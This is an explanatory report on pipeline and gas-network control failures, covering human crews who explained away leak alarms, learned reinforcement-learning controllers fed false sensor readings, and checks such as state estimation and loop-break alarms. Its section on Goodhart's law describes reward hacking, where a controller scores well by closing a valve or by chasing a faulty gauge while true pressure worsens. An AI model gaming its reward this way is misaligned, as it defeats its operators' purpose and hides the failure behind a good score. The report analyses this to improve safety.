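A stop rule is a standing instruction to shut down when nobody has explained an abnormal reading within a fixed time. Enbridge had adopted such a rule after a very similar mistake. In March 1991, the company's Line 3 ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons of crude oil. Staff in the Edmonton control room attributed the readings to column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour.

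Enbridge responded with what staff called the "10-minute rule". Its manual required a shutdown for abnormal pressures or flows "for which a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period". Under that wording, an innocent explanation could remove the need for a shutdown, and the staff at Grand Rapids had had one. By 2010 a procedure for column separation had closed this gap. An operator who could not restore the column within 10 minutes had to shut down the line and close its valves, while the shift lead arranged for field staff to check for a leak. The line could restart only if they found none and the on-call supervisor agreed.

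In May 2010 Enbridge circulated a draft procedure that loosened the 10-minute limit. When staff were starting a line with "known" column separation, they would first calculate how long it should take to fill, and the 10 minutes would begin only after that time had passed. This made sense for a line that someone had deliberately drained into storage tanks, as in the one case where staff had used the draft before. At Marshall, staff had only inferred column separation, from the same readings that the rule was meant to make them question.

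The shift lead used the draft even though he knew Enbridge had not approved it. The draft called for an estimate before startup, but he made his with the pumps already running. The first restart lasted about an hour and the second lasted half an hour. The on-call supervisor had authorised the second without a field check. One operator told investigators that staff had grown used to exceeding the 10-minute limit because column separation often took longer to clear. The NTSB compared this to the culture at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where repeated departures from technical requirements had come to seem normal.

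In its emergency planning, Enbridge estimated the worst possible spill from Line 6B by assuming that the control room would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes. The rule therefore gave managers confidence that any spill would be limited, even though control-room staff no longer followed it consistently.

### San Pedro Bay: eight alarms and seven restarts

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline carried crude oil about 17 miles from Platform Elly, off the California coast, to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021 two container ships dragged their anchors into it during a storm, and nobody told Beta Offshore, the pipeline's operator. Cracks grew in the damaged section for almost nine months.

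The first leak alarm sounded at 4:10 p.m. on 1 October. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) records eight leak alarms, eight pump shutdowns and seven restarts before staff stopped pumping for good at 6:04 the next morning. They ran a pump for about half of those 14 hours.

They had several innocent explanations. A tank that separated water from the oil had malfunctioned earlier in the day, and the mixture in the pipeline had become about half water instead of the usual 0.5 percent. The radio link between the platform and the shore had also been failing, with six communication-loss alarms in one two-hour period. The operator on duty when the first leak alarm sounded assumed it was another false indication, "because it happens to us all the time".

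Both problems were real, and the software also misplaced the leak, putting it at "Mile 0", on the platform, when the oil was escaping several miles away. It calculated the location from pressures at the two ends of the line, a method that becomes less accurate as the leak gets smaller. Staff checked the pumps, meters and visible pipework at the platform and found no oil. They could reasonably conclude that there was no leak on the platform, but they took the result as a sign that the alarm was false.

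Every restart produced a new leak alarm within 10 to 17 minutes. That alone proved little, because oil takes a few minutes to start arriving at the far end of a 17-mile line and the readings at the two ends disagree in the meantime, so a startup can briefly look like a leak. On the third alarm, however, the operator left the pump running for 27 minutes to see whether the system would settle, and the alarm did not clear. The NTSB later found no correlation between the communication-loss alarms and the leak alarms.

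Shortly after midnight the crew ran a better test, keeping one pump on for two hours and comparing meter readings at the two ends by hand. The Long Beach end was receiving 16 to 20 barrels an hour less than the platform was sending. The comparison did not rely on the leak-detection software and ran long enough to rule out a startup effect. The operator stopped the pump but still did not isolate the pipeline. Beta then sent a boat to look for oil in the dark. The boat's crew searched with a spotlight and flashlights, tried to smell oil on the water and reported at 5:10 a.m. that they had found nothing. The operator restarted the pump a minute later.

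The eighth alarm came at 5:28. The day operator, back on shift, stopped the pump and asked for another search in daylight, and at 8:09 the boat's crew found a slick a mile and a half long. A passing vessel had already reported an oil slick to the US Coast Guard at 6:30 the previous evening, and a government satellite had imaged a possible slick at 6:58. Beta received neither report, because nobody yet knew where the oil had come from.

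Beta's emergency procedure, in bold red letters, told staff to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the system indicated one, and then to isolate it by closing valves at three locations, so stopping a pump was only part of what it required. The company could produce no record of practising the procedure in the previous five years, and the operators had received no formal training on the leak-detection system. The day operator had slept only about two and a half hours before his shift, but the NTSB attributed the mistakes to poor training rather than fatigue, partly because his better-rested colleague had agreed with him.

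### Main Pass: doubting the data

An underwater landslide caused the pipeline at Main Pass, southeast of Venice, Louisiana, to fail. The NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* reports that the release occurred at about 7:00 p.m. on 15 November 2023 and totaled about 1.1 million gallons, more than at Marshall.

SCADA data showed changes in pressure and a mismatch between the oil entering and leaving the line. According to Offshore, a trade magazine, a control-room operator and a supervisor at Panther Operating, which ran the pipeline for Third Coast, doubted the data and chose not to shut down. The line kept running until the next morning. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) put the delay at nearly 13 hours. That figure is measured from the first sign of a problem on the gauges, which may not have been when the pipe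 failed, so the leak may have lasted a different length of time.

Inaccurate data was the vaguest explanation in these cases, and so the hardest to disprove. Column separation was easier to test because it implied that the line would fill within a calculable time. Staff who distrust their instruments can dismiss any further reading for the same reason, unless they compare it with another instrument or send someone to look. Pressure changes and a flow mismatch together were also harder to explain than either alone, because one bad flow meter could create a mismatch but would not normally change the pressure readings.

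The enforcement case covered the company's preparations as well as the events of that night. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that in January 2026 PHMSA proposed a $9.6 million penalty, alleging among other things that Third Coast had not established proper emergency procedures or reassessed the line when new risks appeared. S&P Global reported that the penalty was the largest the agency had ever proposed in a pipeline safety case. Offshore's headline described it less precisely as "imposed".

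### How the cases compare

| | Marshall, 2010 | San Pedro Bay, 2021 | Main Pass, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a leak | Zero pressure, repeated leak alarms, much less oil arriving than entering | Eight leak alarms, a shortfall of 16 to 20 barrels an hour | Pressure changes and a flow mismatch |
| Explanation that staff accepted | Column separation | Excess water, communication faults | Inaccurate data |
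| Evidence against it | Flat ground, and pressure that did not recover with pumping | Alarm that persisted with the pump running, and a two-hour manual check | Pressure and flow both abnormal |
| Restarts | Two, with a third approved | Seven | The line kept running |
| What ended the episode | Call from another utility's worker | Final pump stop, then a search in daylight | Shutdown the next morning |
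| Delay | More than 17 hours from rupture to discovery | About 14 hours from first alarm to final pump stop | Nearly 13 hours from first sign to shutdown |
| Oil spilled | 843,444 gallons | About 24,700 gallons (588 barrels) | About 1.1 million gallons |

In all three control rooms, the accepted explanation also gave staff a reason to distrust the instruments, so they largely discounted readings that contradicted it. Staff at Marshall and San Pedro Bay turned to checks that could easily miss a leak. They waited for residents to telephone, inspected the platform, or searched the sea at night. When these checks found nothing, they gave the result too much weight.

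They also restarted pumps to test whether a line would recover. This can help distinguish a leak from a vapour pocket or a startup effect, but if the pipe is broken, it spills more oil. Staff at Marshall and San Pedro Bay restarted pumps repeatedly without agreeing on what result would convince them that the pipe was leaking.

Like the accidents in the 2005 SCADA study, these cases cannot show how often control rooms make this mistake, because investigators have much less to study when a crew shuts down at the first alarm and finds a small leak. The reports do allow rough estimates of how much less oil would have spilled if crews had acted promptly. Without the two restarts, the Marshall spill would have been about 160,000 gallons, and closing the valves nearest the break on the first evening might have reduced it further. PHMSA estimated that about 34 of the 588 barrels spilled at San Pedro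 Bay had escaped within five minutes of the first alarm. Some oil would have kept leaking after a shutdown at that point, but the NTSB concluded that following the company's procedure would have made the spill significantly smaller.

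## How learned controllers behave when a measurement is wrong

Unlike the regulators in Lawrence, which followed a fixed rule, a learned controller follows a rule produced by training. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Engineers call the resulting rule a policy. How a policy responds to a bad reading depends on which readings it receives, what it encountered in training and whether it is still learning.

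### Learned controllers in use

The best-known recent case in the gas industry is Aramco's Fadhili processing plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced in October that its learned controllers were running acid gas removal there. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It reported that the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 percent less power, and that operators intervened much less often. These are a vendor's initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. An earlier Yokogawa controller had run a distillation column for almost a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it for a chemical plant, according to Yokogawa (2023).

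Independent researchers have published more detail on smaller systems. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers live trials on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, run with the building-management company Trane Technologies. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for the cooling valves of a hotel. It has so far run there only "in shadow", with its commands logged but never carried out.

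| System | What it senses | What it commands | What stands between it and the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fadhili gas plant | Yokogawa did not list the sensors | Acid gas removal | It acts directly, within the plant's existing safety functions |
| Darmstadt heating network | Storage temperatures, heat and power demand, equipment status, energy prices | Two heat-and-power units, a boiler and a heat store, every 3 minutes | It acts directly, but rule-based control takes over outside set temperature limits |
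| Two commercial buildings | About 50 readings of plant, weather and load | Setpoints for the existing controllers | The existing controllers follow the setpoints, and take over when no safe action is available |
| Hotel cooling | 21 inputs, including temperatures, humidity, valve position and weather | Valve positions, every 5 minutes | Nothing reaches the valves |

For water distribution, *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes a method that chooses pump setpoints from tank levels, electricity tariffs and demand forecasts, and is introduced gradually alongside the existing routine. Such methods are often not used in a real plant. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11 percent of studies of reinforcement learning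 for buildings had used it in a real building.

None of these systems controls pressure in a gas distribution network or an oil pipeline, so evidence on how a learned controller would behave there has to come from models and neighbouring fields.

### Three controllers in the toy model

In the toy model of the Lawrence accident, the sensed pressure S falls to zero once the crew separates the mains, and the valve opens fully and raises the true pressure to 69 inches of water column. This section replaces the spring in that model with a learned controller.

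A single-gauge policy receives only S. Suppose engineers train it on a simulated network in which the gauge is always on the right main, and reward it for keeping the reading at 12. It should learn to act roughly as the spring does, opening the valve when the reading falls, because that is the correct response everywhere in its training. After the separation, it still opens the valve when the reading falls.

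It is uncertain how the learned controller would respond to readings lower than any in training. If the training readings ranged from 11 to 13 inches, training did not determine its response to a reading of 3. It might treat 3 like 11, in which case the true pressure would settle at 58 inches, or it might open the valve fully, in which case the pressure would reach 69. It might even close the valve, but only by luck. Giving it a memory of recent readings would help less than one might expect. Pressure rarely falls while the valve is opening, but the most similar case in training would be a surge in demand, for which opening the valve further is right.

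A multi-gauge policy also receives readings from elsewhere in the network. Let G be the pressure at gauges on the live mains, and suppose the policy acts on a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the gauge that is about to go bad:

u = clip(u0 + K(12 − [wS + (1 − w)G]), 0, 1)

While the mains are connected, S and G are equal, so every value of w produces the same valve movements and earns the same reward. The training data therefore cannot determine w, although w decides what happens after the separation. With u0 and K as before and S at zero, the model gives these results:

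| Weight on the old main's gauge | True pressure settles at (inches) | Same, in pounds per square inch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.4 |
| One-third | 18 | 0.6 |
| One-half | 23 | 0.8 |
| Two-thirds | 34 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 or more | 69 | 2.5 |

Of two policies with identical training scores, one could thus keep the network safe while the other overpressured it as badly as the spring did. Training might well favour the wrong gauge, because a station's own gauge responds at once, while remote readings arrive every few seconds and sometimes drop out. A policy rewarded for quick corrections may therefore learn to rely on the station's gauge.

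Engineers could include failed gauges in training, and the policy might then learn to discount a reading that disagrees with the rest. That works only while most gauges are right. At Winthrop Avenue, both sensing lines ran to the abandoned main. If there were three gauges and two were on that main, a policy that weighted them equally would produce the result in the two-thirds row of the table, and a policy that followed the majority would open the valve fully.

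A continual learner keeps adjusting its policy after installation. Suppose it computes its reward from the same gauge:

reward = −(12 − S)²

Once the mains are separated and S has reached zero, the reward is −144 whether the valve is open or shut. The controller first opens the valve, as it learned to do in earlier training, and then receives no information that this was a mistake. Its later adjustments depend on chance and the other terms in the reward, not on the true pressure. A small penalty for moving the valve would favour leaving it open. A penalty for opening it, like the one in the hotel controller's reward, would eventually favour closing it and cutting off the customers.

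When a faulty gauge still responds to the valve, training pushes the controller in a definite wrong direction. For example, a gauge with a scaling fault might show a quarter of the true pressure. The fixed rule settles at about 45 inches because it tolerates a small remaining error. The continual learner goes on to 48 inches, where the gauge shows exactly 12 and the reward is highest, so its reward increases as the true pressure moves further from the setpoint.

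Continual learning would have made little difference in Lawrence, where the station fed the network for about half an hour. The hotel controller, for example, updates its policy once a night, so it probably would not have updated in that time. Continual learning is a greater concern with faults that last for days or weeks and are too small to prompt an investigation.

### Experiments with false readings

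The closest experiment to the continual learner's problem comes from a master's thesis on a simulated water network. In *Optimal Real-Time Control of a Water Distribution System undergoing cyber-attacks*, Salaorni (2021) trained a controller to switch two pumps on and off using the levels of two tanks, the time, recent demand and a reading at one junction. He trained it without any false readings, then ran it for simulated weeks in which an attacker falsified tank levels for 18 hours at a time. The false level was 0.1 metres, except in one attack where it was 10 metres, close to the maximum of about 10.7.

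The controller kept its usual pumping pattern. In weeks with low demand it already tended to overfill the tanks, and with true readings its cumulative reward fell steadily because of the overflow penalty. When the attacker reported both tanks as almost empty, the reward rose quickly because the false levels showed no risk of overflow. Salaorni tested a controller that had finished training, so the false reward did not change its behaviour. In a controller that was still learning, the false reward would have strongly reinforced the same pumping pattern.

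Salaorni also trained a second controller on episodes that included false readings, and gave it a flag from a hypothetical perfect detector that showed when an attack was under way. This controller met 90 to 95 percent of demand, compared with 85 to 86 percent for the first, and seldom risked an overflow. But Salaorni wrote that it seemed either not to detect the attacks or to ignore them, and he was unsure whether the flag had any effect. The controller may just have learned a more cautious routine, usually running one pump at a time. Both controllers had only 50 training episodes, and he did not test the second one without attacks. Murillo, Salaorni and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal real-time control of water distribution systems undergoing cyber-physical attacks*, a conference abstract on the same project, reported that the controller met demand without overflowing the tanks, which fits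 the second controller much better than the first.

In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of sensor faults more systematically. They simulated a four-zone building in California in August, with a learned controller that was meant to keep each zone between 19 and 24°C. At random moments, they replaced the temperature readings with random values between 10 and 40°C. Without faults, the zones were outside the comfort range at most 1.4 percent of the time. With 40 percent of readings false, that rose to between 15 and 31 percent, depending on the zone, and with 80 percent false it reached 36 to 60 percent.

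At the highest fault rate, the energy cost was 27 percent lower than with no faults, so anyone judging the controller by energy cost would have concluded that it was improving.

The same team then added two trained components. One predicted the current temperature from past readings and control actions, and the other chose between that prediction and the raw reading. With 40 percent of readings false, time outside the comfort range dropped to less than 3 percent in every zone. The protection was weaker in a test where each fault lasted five minutes, which by a rough calculation again made about 40 percent of readings false. The unprotected controller did somewhat worse than before, with zones out of range 18 to 43 percent of the time, but the protected one worsened far more, to between 1 and 18 percent. A predictor that works from recent readings has fewer correct ones to use when several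 in a row are wrong.

The false reading at Lawrence was harder to handle than any in these tests because it was permanent and began as a believable slow decline. Xu and colleagues also assumed that the first days of data from a new building would contain no faults, so that the predictor could learn from them.

Memory helps with short interruptions in other fields too. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tested cooperating software agents with one agent's audio input set to zero for half of the steps. The success rate of a model that maintained an estimate of its surroundings fell from 91.4 to 85.2 percent, while a model that only joined its inputs together succeeded 30.9 percent of the time. *MEMBOT* (2025), a robotics paper, notes that few studies have focused on sensor dropout and that most assume readings are noisy but always present. Engineers working on gas or water networks therefore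 have little research from other fields to draw on for long faults that produce plausible readings.

Engineers could at least test a policy before installing it. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) proposes a way to calculate how much observation error a policy can tolerate before its performance becomes unacceptable. The result depends on which errors the engineers think to include, because a policy could tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail when one gauge is measuring the wrong main.

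### When the plant differs from the training

A learned controller can perform badly even when every reading is accurate, if the plant differs from the one it trained on. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained policies to calm a simulated chaotic flow using eight sensors and four actuators, then moved the sensors by small random amounts. Performance dropped significantly, even for a network that received the new sensor positions as an input. Training across many slightly different layouts restored most of the lost performance.

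That remedy works when a utility moves its gauges and records their new positions. At Winthrop Avenue, the ends of the sensing lines stayed in place while the connections between the pipes changed. A policy that took sensor positions as an input would have received the correct coordinates, with no indication that the pipe being measured no longer supplied any customers.

Lademann and colleagues compared a learned controller with a rule-based one, both in simulation and on the real Darmstadt heating network. They calibrated the simulator to within 6 percent of measured electrical energy and 5 percent of measured gas energy over two days. In 90 simulated days, the learned controller did better on most measures. Its operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8 for the rule-based controller, and its shortfall below the target temperature was 0.9°C against 1.1°C. In three days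 on the real network, the learned controller cost slightly more (8.6 cents against 8.3), and its temperature shortfall was 3.5°C against 1.1°C. The real trial was short and its two runs began from different conditions, but the advantage seen in simulation did not carry over to the real network.

Ali and colleagues found a subtler problem when they built a simulator from a building's records. Existing controls open the cooling valves when rooms are hot, so hot rooms and open valves often appear together in the records. On some equipment the simulator reproduced this correlation as cause and effect, so a policy trained on it would learn that opening a cooling valve warms a room. They dropped the simulator for their next version. When they connected the earlier controller to the hotel's live data, fans were off in 23 percent of the readings from one type of unit, although they were always on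 in the training data.

Some policies transfer better from simulation to real equipment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a policy trained on a digital model of a house ran the real heating without further tuning, and the heat pump's supply temperature stayed fairly steady at around 34°C. Sunshine still made some rooms too warm when their heating valves were fully closed, so no valve policy could have prevented it.

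### Proxies that fail under optimisation and proxies that fail when the plant changes

Discussions of AI safety often explain failures like these by Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone makes it a target. The corresponding failure in reinforcement learning is called reward hacking, in which a controller earns a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Ali and colleagues avoided a simple case of this in their hotel controller. They set the bonus for using less energy than a target to zero, because a permanently closed valve would have earned it while the rooms became uncomfortable.

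The energy meter in that example is accurate and on the right equipment. Low energy use is a reasonable sign of good control until a controller optimizes for it strongly enough to find that closing the valve also lowers it. In Lawrence, a construction crew's work made the proxy unreliable, and it would have been unreliable for any controller that used the same sensing lines.

Weakening the optimisation is a sensible response to reward hacking, but in the toy model the equivalent change, making the regulator a tenth as sensitive, would only delay the accident.

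The two failures also differ in how well the controller does by its own measure. A controller that is hacking its reward has an excellent score. The regulators in Lawrence were doing badly by their own measure, because the sensed pressure kept falling although the valves were wide open. Engineers could have set an alarm for that, but reward hacking offers no such sign. The failure of Salaorni's water controller was more deceptive, because an outsider had falsified the readings and the score rose as well.

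Goodhart's law's warning about scores applies here. A reward computed from a proxy cannot show whether the proxy still represents what people care about, so someone has to measure the outcome separately. The hotel team, for example, estimates energy savings with a statistical model that uses no signals from the controller. The remedies for Goodhart's law apply less well. A search for loopholes in the reward before installation would have found nothing wrong in Lawrence, because the fault did not yet exist, and a better formula would also have failed if it used measurements from the abandoned main.

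Continual learning can combine the two problems. A change in the plant makes the reading wrong, and the controller then optimises the wrong reading, as with the gauge that showed a quarter of the true pressure. Ali and colleagues acknowledged the risk for their temperature forecaster, which learns every five minutes, so a bad reading becomes a bad training example. They limited how far any single reading can change the model. After three recorded one-off spikes, its forecasts recovered within one to nine cycles, or 45 minutes at most. This protection relies on the next reading being correct. A gauge on the wrong pipe would give a plausible but wrong reading every five minutes, and each one could move the model a little further.

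### The case for learned control

A spring-loaded regulator has only one reading and nothing to compare it with. A learned controller could use dozens of readings, as the one in the Trane trials did. In the toy model, a policy that relied on the gauges in the live mains held the network at exactly 12 inches throughout the accident, which no adjustment of the regulator's spring could have achieved.

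Learned forecasts could also expose a bad reading. The hotel forecaster predicted temperatures five minutes ahead with an average error of 0.1 to 0.4°C, depending on the type of equipment, and reported its previous error with each forecast to show how far the forecast could be trusted. A similar forecaster on a gas network would predict a rise in pressure when a valve opened. In Lawrence, its predictions would have been wrong within minutes, and the error would have kept growing. Whether this warning helped would depend on what the engineers had connected it to.

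Ordinary performance also matters because accidents are rare and utilities run their equipment all day. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a learned controller that ran a real building's cooling for two months. According to the review, it improved temperature control by 68 percent over the best rule-based alternative without using more energy. These results may not transfer to gas networks, where a few minutes of overpressure can burn down houses, but they show that the disappointing Darmstadt result does not hold everywhere.

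The spring's one remaining advantage is that engineers can predict how it will fail, as NiSource did in its 2015 notice. Nobody could write such a notice for the multi-gauge policy from its training scores. Engineers would have to simulate disconnecting each gauge in turn, and then each group of gauges that a single construction job could cut off together.

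## Checking that a measurement still describes the system being controlled

The easiest check on a gauge is to find out where its tap connects. When planning a job, an engineer follows the sensing line to the main, then the main to the customers, noting every valve and joint on the way. If the job will close or cut every route between the tap and the customers, someone has to move the tap first.

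With the maps NiSource drew after the accident, this check would have taken minutes for South Union Street and would have prevented the overpressure. But it depends on accurate records, and someone has to repeat it whenever the pipes change.

### Point-to-point verification

US pipeline companies must already trace some of their readings. The rule for liquid pipelines in the eCFR (the official online edition of US federal regulations) requires "a point-to-point verification between SCADA displays and related field equipment" when companies add or move field equipment, or change equipment or displays in other ways that affect safety. Slides from PHMSA show the same wording for gas pipelines.

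PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) describes how the agency expects staff to check an instrument. They confirm its physical location and its place in the sequence of devices at the site. They then measure the value in the field, compare it with the value on every display that shows it, check the alarm settings, and record the date and their names. They must verify every safety-related point that has changed, not just a sample. If the control room is already using a reading, they should verify it the same day.

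PHMSA regards operating the device as the most rigorous check. If that would disrupt the pipeline too much, staff may use a simulated signal instead, but only sparingly, and they should feed it in as close to the device as possible. A simulated signal tests everything from the instrument to the screen, but it cannot reveal that the instrument is on the wrong pipe.

Companies decide for themselves which points are safety-related, and some have done it badly. Pipeline Performance Group, a consultancy, quotes an enforcement notice to a company that could not show any written criteria for choosing them. Smaller gas control rooms, such as those with fewer than 250,000 services and no compressor station, are exempt from the verification duty.

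In the Merrimack Valley, a perfect verification on the morning of the accident would have found nothing wrong, because the pressures on the screens in Columbus came from live mains and were correct. The reading that mattered went from a cast-iron pipe to a diaphragm and never appeared on a display, so the rule as PHMSA explains it did not cover it. The same procedure applied to sensing lines would have caught the problem, but only if abandoning a main half a mile away had counted as a change to the regulator station.

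In the Marshall accident, tracing might have revealed that an inspection had cut off the transmitters at Niles. It would not have found a fault in the zero pressure reading at Marshall, because that reading was valid.

### Range and rate limits

A limit check compares a reading with a fixed maximum and minimum, or its rate of change with a fixed maximum. It takes almost no effort and catches dead transmitters, broken wires and values that no intact system could produce, but it misses wrong readings that are still plausible.

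Columbia Gas had pressure limits on the live mains. Its 2018 construction review told the crew to contact the measurement department if the pressure rose or fell beyond set points. The SCADA system also had alarms. The pressure began to jump at 3:57 p.m. According to the NTSB, a high-pressure alarm sounded at 4:04, when a monitoring point in South Lawrence read 15.02 inches of water column, and another sounded at 4:05, when the pressure in Andover was 16.94 inches. The control-room operator called a technician at 4:06. A rapid-change alarm, which might be expected first, sounded at 4:07. The Lawrence fire department received its first notification at 4:11.

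The limits worked, but the first alarm took seven minutes and nobody could act on it from the control room. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that NiSource continually monitor main pressures during such work and station people where they could shut the system down at once. A NiSource subsidiary had already received a warning in Pittsburgh in 2013, when a crew connecting a main did not monitor the pressure and it swung from 12 inches to 2 pounds per square inch three times.

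A limit on the sensed pressure would have been less useful than one on the pressure in the live mains. The toy model shows why once it includes rates of change, which are invented like its other numbers. The abandoned main loses half an inch of pressure a minute, and a fully open valve at first raises the pressure in the live mains by 2 inches a minute. The valve is fully open after 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and the live mains reach 45 inches after half an hour. A low-pressure alarm set at 10 inches on the abandoned main would sound after four minutes, when the live mains are at about 17 inches. It would also mislead staff, because the usual response to low pressure is to add gas.

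At Marshall, the low-pressure alarm came during a planned shutdown, when staff expected pressures to fall. A fixed limit does not adjust for an expected drop. Enbridge could have set a separate limit for a stopped line, which should hold some pressure behind its closed valves. The reading of zero would have stayed below that limit all night.

### Comparing independent gauges

A second gauge adds information only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Two gauges of different makes, with separate power supplies and taps, drift and break independently. But if both taps are on the same main, one closed valve disconnects both gauges from the customers.

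Suppose one construction job in a thousand isolates a given main by mistake. Two gauges on that main will both be wrong in one job in a thousand, as often as a single gauge. If they were on mains that crews isolate independently, both would be wrong in one job in a million. The real rate for gauges on separate mains is somewhere in between, since a project that replaces every main in a street can isolate both.

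Engineers can test for this on a map of the network. For each pair of gauges, they look for a single valve closure or pipe cut that would separate both from the customers. If one exists, the pair counts as one gauge for the purpose of validation. The two sensing lines at Winthrop Avenue fail this test. (Whether the two regulators they served were adequate protection for each other is a separate question about equipment.)

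The monitoring points in South Lawrence and Andover could have provided this check. Their pressure readings rose above 15 inches of water column while the sensed pressure at Winthrop Avenue fell below 12, so a comparison would have shown the readings diverging almost from the start. Nothing at the station could make that comparison, because a spring-loaded regulator cannot receive a remote reading.

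When two gauges disagree, engineers need a third gauge or physical reasoning to tell which one is wrong. Such reasoning was available in Lawrence, because pressure should not fall while a valve is opening wide unless demand is very high.

At Marshall, the pressure at the station, the pressure downstream and the volume arriving at Sarnia were all far too low. These readings came from independent instruments, so after a formal comparison staff could not have blamed instrument error. They could still have blamed column separation, which affects all three readings.

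### Mass balance and state estimation

Mass balance compares what enters a system with what leaves it. Leak-detection models in oil pipelines use this method, but it is harder to apply to a gas distribution network because utilities seldom know how much gas every customer is using from minute to minute.

State estimation is a more general form of the same idea. The software has a model of the network and more readings than it strictly needs. It finds the pressures and flows that fit all the readings best, then examines what is left over. The difference between a reading z and the model's best-fitting value ẑ is called the residual. The software divides each residual by σ, the gauge's usual error, then squares and adds:

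J = Σ (z − ẑ)² / σ²

If the model is right and the gauges have only their ordinary random errors, J follows a chi-square distribution. Its shape depends on the number of spare readings, which is the number of readings minus the number of quantities estimated. If J is too large to be due to chance, at least one reading, or the model, is wrong. Engineers call this check a bad-data test.

Suppose there are three gauges, two on the cast-iron main and one on the plastic main, each with a usual error of 0.2 inches. In the model, the mains are connected and share one pressure, so all three readings measure the same quantity and two are spare. With two spare readings, the probability that J exceeds x by chance is e^(−x/2), so J should exceed 5.99 only 5 percent of the time.

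One minute after the crew separates the mains, the two old gauges show 11.5 inches and the new one shows 12.4. The best single estimate is their average, 11.8, which leaves residuals of −0.3, −0.3 and +0.6. The squared residuals add up to 0.54, and dividing by 0.04 gives a J of 13.5. The test detects the fault well before any pressure alarm would.

The usual next step is to drop the reading with the largest residual and fit the rest again. That reading comes from the gauge on the plastic main, the only one that measures the customers' pressure. Once the software drops it, the two remaining gauges agree perfectly, J falls to zero, and the estimator reports a network that is slightly short of gas. The test correctly detects an error, but the procedure discards the accurate reading because the model has the wrong pipes connected.

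A wrong model can also pass the test. With gauges only on the old main, J would stay near zero even as that pipe emptied. If the software also estimates customer demand, it can fit nearly any readings. For example, when the old main is at 11.5 inches and the valve is two-thirds open, the toy model fits both values exactly with a demand of 1.6 times normal, which is believable on a cold evening.

One sensible defence is to cap the demand that the software may infer. The toy fault would exceed the cap soon afterwards, since by 11 inches the implied demand is 2.3 times normal. The other defence is to fit the readings to several versions of the network, including one with the bypass closed, which would have matched all three gauges in the example. Someone has to think of the alternatives first, and the obvious time to list them is when planning the job.

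Enbridge's leak-detection model made roughly this kind of comparison. Either a vapour pocket or a broken pipe could explain the first imbalance. The two explanations would have implied different readings as pumping continued, but nobody had the software fit both and track which one no longer matched the data.

### Response tests

A response test shows whether the controller's own action has the expected effect, whereas the checks so far look at readings. If a valve opens and the sensed pressure does not respond within a set time, something between the valve and the gauge is broken.

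Makers of industrial temperature controllers have sold this check for years, usually as a "loop-break alarm". The controllers run heaters in ovens and similar equipment, where a sensor that falls out of place leaves the heater on at full power. Omron explains in the manual for its E5CK controller that when the output reaches its maximum or minimum, the temperature should begin to rise or fall after a short delay. If it does not move in the predicted direction within a fixed time, the alarm activates.

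Small differences in the rule matter a good deal. The manual for the Watlow Series 988 describes an optional check that waits until the heater has been at maximum for a set period. If the temperature has not changed by at least 5°F in either direction, the controller switches to manual at zero output. In Lawrence the sensed pressure was falling, and a gas version of this rule, taken literally, would have counted the fall as a response. In the toy model, it would start to detect a problem only after 24 minutes, when the old main was empty and the live mains were at about 40 inches.

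Another Watlow manual, for the EZ-ZONE PM, describes a separate "loop reversed" error that closes this gap by flagging a reading that moves the wrong way. It also lists misplaced sensors among the causes of a broken loop, which is close to what happened at Winthrop Avenue. The manual includes deactivating the check among its suggested remedies.

ABB's *1/4 DIN Multi-Recipe Profile Controller C360 User Guide* describes a "loop break monitor" that, despite its name, checks one of the controller's own output signals rather than the whole loop. It would presumably detect a cut wire but not the fault in Lawrence, where the regulators responded correctly to their control signals and the problem was further along the loop.

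The most suitable rule for a gas regulator is in Omron's *E5@C Digital Temperature Controllers User’s Manual*. The alarm it describes goes off if the reading differs from the setpoint by more than a chosen amount and has not moved closer by a second chosen amount within a chosen time, even if the output has not reached its limit.

### Setting the test on the toy model

Those three numbers have to be interpreted carefully, because they can make a healthy regulator look broken. When demand rises by 20 percent in the toy model, the valve opens and the pressure falls to 11.84 inches and stays there. A rule that raised an alarm whenever the pressure failed to rise after the valve opened would give a false alarm every dinner time, when demand goes up.

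The level should therefore be set beyond any error that ordinary demand can cause. Suppose recorded demand never exceeds 1.8 times normal. At that demand, the pressure settles at 11.37 inches with the valve 73 percent open. An error of 0.75 inches, or a pressure of 11.25 inches, would require almost twice normal demand. The rule can therefore be to declare the loop broken if the sensed pressure is more than 0.75 inches low and does not recover by at least 0.1 inches within the time limit.

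After the separation, the old main falls to 11.25 inches in 90 seconds and the timer starts. The true pressure when the alarm operates depends on the limit:

| Time limit | Alarm operates after | True pressure by then (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.5 minutes | 14.5 |
| 5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 21 |
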